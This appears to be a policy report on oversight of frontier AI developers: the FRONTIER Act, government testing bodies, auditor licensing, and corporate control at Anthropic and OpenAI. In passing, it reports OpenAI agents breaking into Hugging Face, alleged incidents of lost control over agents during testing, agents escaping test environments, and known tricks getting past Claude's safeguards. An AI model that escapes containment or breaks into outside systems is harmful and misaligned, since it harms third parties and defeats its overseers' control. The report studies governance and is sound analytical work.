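The White House Accord is the closest thing to a national rule on outside examination. Trump signed it in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes mostly voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and says the accord left open the possibility of regulation. Companies that signed can choose and dismiss their auditors. Even so, the accord may have contributed to OpenAI's embedded assessments.

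The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would replace promises with legal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels, each adding to the duties of the one below.

| Level | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
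| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the top level would contain about five companies.

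The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the auditor at the middle level needs no licence and checks only whether a developer follows its own published framework. A developer with a modest framework could pass easily, although the Commerce Department would set minimum contents for frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill itself, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

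It is not entirely clear whether the government would see the whole audit. One clause requires the developer to send officials a redacted copy. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to give the Commerce Department the unredacted version. The second clause seems to cover the audit report, since the developer must publish it, but a company could argue that the first overrides it because it deals specifically with audits.

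Verifiers at the top level would have more power. They could ask for unredacted records and access to staff. They would also judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model by emergency order.

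None of this is law. In mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors and had not left committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan now wants to change that. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, but no bill text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

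The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Trump could also veto whatever passes.

### Government testers

A government can also examine models with its own staff. The best-known bodies do this without any legal right to see a model.

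| Body | Legal footing | Access | What it publishes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department; no statute of its own | Models before and after release, by agreement | Research, testing software and some results | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the Commerce Department; agreements with developers | Models before release, by agreement; open weights freely | Guidance and some evaluations | Nothing |
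| International network of institutes | Agreement among governments | Whatever its members can obtain | Joint tests and shared methods | Nothing |
| European AI Office | The AI Act | Documents, interfaces and source code | Guidance; decisions about companies | Answers, access and changes to a model |

The British institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart followed within months and took its present name, CAISI, in 2025. Their first joint pre-release test, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed that publicly known tricks could get round the model's safeguards. The institutes could inform Anthropic's decision but had no power to delay the release. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and customers could not read the findings until the institutes published their report on 19 November.

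Developers have reasons to cooperate with government testers, who can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that a company cannot legally obtain, and who do not charge for the work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

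An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept American testing voluntary. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this framework to create a licence or permit for new models. Gottheimer introduced his American AI Security Act in November with the Republican Mike Lawler. It would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, access before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

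That bill would turn a government tester's influence into control. It would give that control to an intelligence agency, which might prefer to keep quiet about a dangerous hacking ability that it could use itself. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency that missed it would lose its veto.

Testers can evaluate open-weight models without the developer's permission. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found them much more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well be sound, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so it struggles to look neutral when it publishes bad news about a Chinese company.

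Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, founded the international network in November 2024. They test the same models with the same methods and investigate why their results differ. This work could eventually let one country rely on another's tests. For now, a developer could refuse testing by every institute except the European AI Office without breaking any law on testing, at least in Britain and the United States.

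### Enforcement so far

The largest public case against a frontier developer relies on much older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He is suing for unfair competition, which covers misleading the public, and public nuisance, which covers harm to rights that a community shares.

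According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. OpenAI and the state may count incidents differently, and no court has tested the claim yet. If the figures hold up, the subpoena brought out within weeks incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed in months of voluntary reports.

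Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $265,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a violation, which could multiply the total many thousands of times. The requests for a court order and for the surrender of profits are probably the greater threat.

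OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that California's suit singles out one company over a problem that every major developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and adults.

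Developers cannot escape a general law by staying under a threshold. But a judge applying it has to decide which safeguards are adequate, with no agreed standard and with expert witnesses paid by each side. The case could also take years.

The European Commission normally begins enforcement by sending a developer a formal request for information, with a deadline, and can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. The Commission normally has to find the answers insufficient before it evaluates a model to check compliance, although it can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk. Much of what follows therefore depends on these requests, and outsiders usually see neither the questions nor the replies. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

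### What a licence gives an auditor

Fathom, an American non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, favours licensing, arguing that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods while the government held them all to one public standard and revoked the licence of any whose work failed. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be in a better position than Apollo is at OpenAI, because it would have a legal right to records and the developer could not edit its report before the government read it.

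It still could not block anything itself. Financial auditors have more power because rules generally bar a company from selling shares to the American public unless an independent auditor has examined its accounts. An auditor who refuses to sign is therefore withholding something the company needs. No regime in the first table makes a model's release depend on an examiner's signature.

A verifier would also depend on the officials who license it. A new Under Secretary, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would grant licences and could revoke one if, for instance, technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. A government that wanted a favourable verdict on a national champion could find such grounds and use them to pressure the verifier. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry,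 which would make such pressure easier to notice.

The small number of clients creates a harder problem. Suppose five developers each need one verifier. If a single verifier serves them all, each developer provides a fifth of its fees, so it can afford to lose one, but it could repeat a mistake for all of them, as Irregular did. If each developer has its own verifier, each verifier depends on one developer for all its income from this work. Verifiers with other business would be less exposed, unless that business came from the same developers.

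Revoking a licence is also difficult when few firms hold one. After American authorities prosecuted Arthur Andersen in 2002 over its work for Enron, its clients had to move to the four large firms that remained. Three years later one of the four, KPMG, admitted selling unlawful tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought they feared leaving only three large firms. An AI regulator with only two competent verifiers would face the same choice if one of them broke the rules.

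The FRONTIER Act also gives verifiers an incentive to list every weakness they can imagine. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This encourages vigilance, but a regulator that receives forty warnings in each report may overlook a serious one.

AI verifiers have no settled equivalent of the agreed rules and company ledgers that accountants use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, wrote that requirements such as third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill partly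 addresses the lack of methods by having each applicant propose its own for approval. But if verifiers use different methods and a developer may choose its verifier, it can pick one whose method it expects to pass.

### Who can afford the rules

Critics of regulation often claim that it protects large companies, because they can spread the cost over more business. Suppose an audit and the staff to support it cost $10 million a year. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's middle threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the $10 million would be 3% of that. For OpenAI, which spends about $50 billion a year, it would be 0.02%.

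The thresholds remove much of this disadvantage for smaller developers. A university or start-up that spends less than $1 billion over three years would only have to file reports, and only if it trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B used. The heaviest duties would fall on about five companies that can easily afford them. Companies just above the middle threshold have the strongest grounds for complaint, because they compete with OpenAI and would bear a proportionally 150 times larger cost.

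Differences between state laws may burden small firms more than any one law does. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, told a Washington panel that inconsistent rules could drive some services out of states where compliance is too hard. Large companies would also like a single national standard, so the argument serves their interests, though it may still be right.

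The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The regulator could therefore exempt companies already covered, but if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, it would have to ask Congress for power over them. Rising spending would, however, bring more developers over the thresholds over time.

There is stronger evidence that regulation concentrates the market for auditors. In 2002 Congress created a board to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left that market over the next few years. They also found that these firms had been doing poorer work and that their clients got better audits afterwards. The four largest firms audited about 97% of Britain's 350 largest listed companies in the late 2010s, but their dominance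 is due more to earlier mergers and the needs of multinational clients than to registration.

In California, AB 1405's registry could admit many auditors, while the verification organisations recognised under SB 813 would be a smaller group with higher standing. Customers who can't judge quality themselves would probably prefer the smaller group, even though the law doesn't require them to.

Organisations that want audits help to write the rules, and so do developers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying Reuters in Persian, describes a federal bill that lets laboratories pay their own evaluators, and quotes Anthropic as saying that the bill highlights proposals the company had made earlier in the year. This influence doesn't prove that the rules serve the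 organisations that helped to write them, since few people outside those organisations understand the subject well enough to draft a law on it. But a developer that helps to design its own evaluation is unlikely to suggest that somebody else should choose the evaluator, and in every American regime in the table the developer chooses.

Medical devices in Europe show what can happen when a legislature tightens the rules for private examiners. Manufacturers there choose and pay a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has authorised to certify devices. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection body, was certifying its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. After the scandal broke in 2010, the EU introduced unannounced inspections and made every notified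 body apply again for authorisation. Their number fell from about 80 to fewer than 40, manufacturers could not get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed its own deadlines by several years.

The FRONTIER Act builds in a delay of this kind. The very largest developers would have a year to retain a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If no applicant met the standard, the duty would never begin, and slow licensing would delay it. If only one applicant qualified, about five companies would have a year to sign up with the same verifier.

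## Who can stop a training run or a release

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could report a dangerous model but would have to wait for an official to act. Unless an official or a court steps in, the developer's managers decide whether a training run goes ahead and a model is released. A few people can overrule those managers because they sit on the board, choose its members or hold enough votes to replace it.

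Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to examine because it had to publish its charter and main contracts before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Seven directors oversee Dario Amodei and the other managers who run the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects a majority of the directors through a special share that carries no claim on profits.

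The listing changed who controls the other three seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held seats elected by common shareholders, while a third director held one elected by preferred investors. Now a general shareholder vote fills all three seats, and a single new share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote. Issuing more stock can't dilute that percentage, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which puts the founders' ownership of the company at only about 10%.

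The trust's majority is weaker than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. It expects the founders to control that committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it, which Nasdaq allows because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

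If the trust's three directors want to stop a release and the founders don't, the three need a fourth vote, probably from the director whom the founders' committee approved. If that director sides with the founders, the trust can't install a replacement without the same committee's agreement. Directors have a legal duty to use their own judgement, so they might not vote in blocs. But in a serious dispute, neither side can count on a majority. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, and if that rule still applies, an empty fourth seat would favour Amodei.

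The trust can't dismiss the CEO directly either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can act only through the directors it elects. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the S-1 also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a training run was dangerous could advise against it or try to change the board, which would take time.

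The founders have to agree among themselves as well. Each has one vote on how to use their special share, so four of the seven normally decide. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. If a fraction $a$ of the ordinary votes favours a proposal, the total in favour is

$$0.501a + 0.499a = a,$$

so a deadlock among the founders hands the decision to the ordinary shareholders. Amodei alone doesn't control the company's general vote, although he has a large say in it.

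The special share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further period of 450 days, after which the company takes the share back without payment. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors, while the trust kept its own rights. The board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, so an investor would need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors.

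How far the trust would use its power depends partly on its members. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since none of the four made a career in AI safety, though outsiders may find it easier to question the field's assumptions.

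Other shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust. Under its original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees. Employees have their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters.

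Anthropic's listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue the company for failing to balance its duties as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can bring such a suit. In an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. A university endowment could therefore take the directors to court for ignoring the public benefit, though it would probably lose, because judges defer to any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person might make.

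### Suppliers with shares but no votes

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, so neither company can use them to stop a training run. That also applies to the seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, that bought another $26 billion of stock on the same terms in a private sale alongside the public one.

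Their contracts matter more. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (a form of loan) in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Google can tie some of its promised funding to revenue targets. A long delay in releasing models could reduce Anthropic's revenue and so make that money harder to get. Zinner sensibly cautions that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

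Anthropic also owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts for the twelve months from the end of September, an average of $5.9 billion a month. Most of this is for computing, which the company presumably has to pay for even if the chips sit idle. But the listing brought in about $117 billion after expenses, and Mowshowitz puts its cash before that at $131 billion. Together they would cover the year's commitments about three and a half times. Anthropic can therefore afford to pause training for a few months, especially as its existing models would keep earning money. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, since its commitments total roughly $900 billion.

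Amazon, Google and the other suppliers can still limit what Anthropic trains by withholding chips, but a supplier that did so to enforce caution would lose rental income and damage its own investment.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI gives one outside body a more direct power to stop a release. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the company that develops the models and can remove them, although it owned only about 26% of the shares at the restructuring. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware's attorney general made this power a condition of accepting the restructuring. At the time, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but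 not the company's, while nearly every other director sat on both.

What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 is a reason for caution about any such power. The company's non-profit board, which had undisputed authority over it, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Investors pressed for his return. Microsoft, the largest investor and also OpenAI's main cloud supplier, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

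OpenAI's directors had the right to remove Altman but not enough control to make his removal last. They couldn't run the company without its staff, who could leave for another company with enough chips to continue their work. The board also explained its decision badly, which may have mattered just as much. A committee that blocked one release and published its reasons might have more success, because employees are less likely to resign over a delay than over the firing of their chief executive.

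OpenAI has also stopped work voluntarily. It paused training in August and September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume. The Astra series continued after that, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on ARC Prize's leaderboard by December.

The table compares the two companies with Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the shareholder votes.

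| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides, with other managers | Decides, with other managers | Decides, and can outvote all other shareholders |
| Safety committee | Two directors | A foundation committee that can halt a release | No body with a veto over Zuckerberg |
| Board | Can dismiss the chief executive | Can dismiss the chief executive | Zuckerberg can replace it |
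| Trust or foundation | Elects four of seven directors, one only with a committee's consent | Appoints and removes the directors | None |
| Large outside shareholders | Amazon and Google, without general votes | Microsoft, without power to appoint the board | Zuckerberg can outvote them |
| Computing suppliers | Amazon, Google and others could slow training | Microsoft, Amazon and others could slow training | Meta owns most of its computing power |

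On paper, OpenAI has the strongest mechanism for stopping a training run or release, and Meta has the weakest. But outsiders cannot tell from a charter whether a committee will use its veto, and a controlling shareholder who worried about safety could stop a project faster than any committee.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Frontier developers also set rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists abilities that should trigger stronger precautions, such as dramatically speeding up AI research. These rules constrain managers only if someone concludes that a model has reached one of their thresholds.

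Under the version of the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made that judgement and then informed the board and the trust. In November 2026 the officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder with one of the seven votes on the founders' special share. The person applying the rule therefore has a great deal to lose if the company stops, though this doesn't make his judgement wrong, and few people understand the models better.

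METR began questioning Anthropic's judgement of the research threshold months before its November assessment. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that models automating research posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) objects that this argument left out acceleration that comes before full automation. METR also doubted the surveys in which employees estimated how much AI helped them. It published one review of the report as it stood in late April and another that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes. METR (2026) expected the public report to change accordingly, so in this case the evaluator had some influence over the text, though the decision stayed with Anthropic.

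In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company as noticeably less confident in that rating, because its best tests of models on research tasks no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the new definitions as more detailed.

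In November, METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, and added that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the policy, thought the models had probably crossed the threshold.

McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. According to ETV Bharat, he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. He didn't say in his post whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later.

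Much of this disagreement comes from choices that the policy leaves to whoever interprets it. If the line is at 2, METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above it, counting only the noise in the scores. A company that acts when it has probably crossed the line would carry on, while one that acts when it can't rule out having crossed it would stop or add safeguards. Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, when it applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone make biological weapons.

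The result also depends on the baseline. Versions of the policy from 2025 compared a year's progress with the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025. If, for illustration, progress in METR's period was already 1.3 times as fast as in the earlier one, a ratio of 1.9 becomes about 2.5, well above the threshold. The older definition also concerned effective computing power, which benchmarks measure only indirectly. Two honest people could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and at present Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met.

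An outside evaluator could make the judgement, or the company could be required to get its approval. The objections are that an evaluator would also have an interest, since it might prefer the more alarming reading, and that nobody elected it. An easier reform would be for the company to set the measure, the baseline and the burden of proof before it sees the results.

### What one company's pause achieves

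Crossing a threshold also matters less than it once did. When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and it no longer commits to pausing when a competitor is close behind. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 similarly lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

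Anthropic's reasoning has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose one company leads the field by $L$ months and pauses for $P$ months while everyone else continues at the same speed. After $L$ months the next company reaches the point where the leader stopped, so the pause delays the best available model by

$$\min(P, L).$$

A leader two months ahead that paused for six would delay the frontier by two months and finish four months behind. If several companies pause together, the delay is limited to their lead over the best developer that didn't join. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. A pause by all the closed developers would delay the frontier by about that much if the open developers didn't take part. The delay might be longer, because the followers learn from the leaders' models, or shorter if the followers hurried to take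 advantage.

This argument applies only to pauses meant to slow the whole field. If a developer's training run is unsafe, for instance because its agents keep escaping from their test environment, stopping the run prevents accidents whatever rivals do. The size of the developer's lead does not matter in that case, and abandoning a unilateral commitment to pause unsafe runs is harder to defend.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei blamed the speed of recent progress mainly on AI's growing ability to build its successors, and urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. But as Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

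Critics reply that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before while its chief executive called for restraint. Mowshowitz adds that the business plan in the S-1 depends on AI improving itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's actions are consistent with its call for restraint if only a joint slowdown would work. But a company that believed this would behave much like one that merely wanted its competitors to slow down, and outsiders have little way to tell which is true of Anthropic except by what it gives up when others accept its terms. The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, which leaves nobody to enforce a joint slowdown.

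### Rivals and competition law

Rivals who agree to slow down may also break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay releases looks like an agreement to supply less. Public safety isn't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its claim that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

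Even a public invitation carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with stock analysts to signal that it would stop competing with its only rival on price. An essay about catastrophic risk is different from an offer to raise prices, but a lawyer would still want each company to decide and announce separately. The companies may safely share information about security holes, ask the Justice Department in advance for its view of a proposed agreement, or lobby together for a law. Congress could exempt a narrow safety agreement from antitrust law. Without an exemption, a small company trying to catch up might sue the large ones for holding the market back.

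### Staff, evaluators and governments

Employees can stop a project if enough of them refuse to work on it, since they are harder to replace than almost anything else a developer needs. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used this power to bring back the company's chief executive. Staff have since called for restraint in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which gives them influence but is not binding. Someone who resigns gives up money and perhaps a say in the company. According to Rijo, Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose the special class of stock that lets them vote on some matters. Many employees also own shares, so a long pause would cost them money.

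An evaluator can publish its findings or withdraw. METR published its findings in November, with Anthropic's redactions. Withdrawing might embarrass a developer that had advertised the evaluator's presence, but the evaluator would lose its access, and the developer could invite somebody less demanding. Threatening to withdraw is therefore most useful when a company needs public confidence, as Anthropic did before its listing.

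A government can issue orders, sue, and demand information. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report of about 100 pages, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. This would require no new law and would let members of Congress see the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

Governments sometimes push developers to be less cautious. In 2026 the American Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the limits the company placed on military use of its models. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation. If the label had stood, other suppliers to the military would have had a reason to avoid Claude. A developer that can refuse a government customer and win in court is freer to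 stop its own work, and also freer to continue when officials want it to stop.
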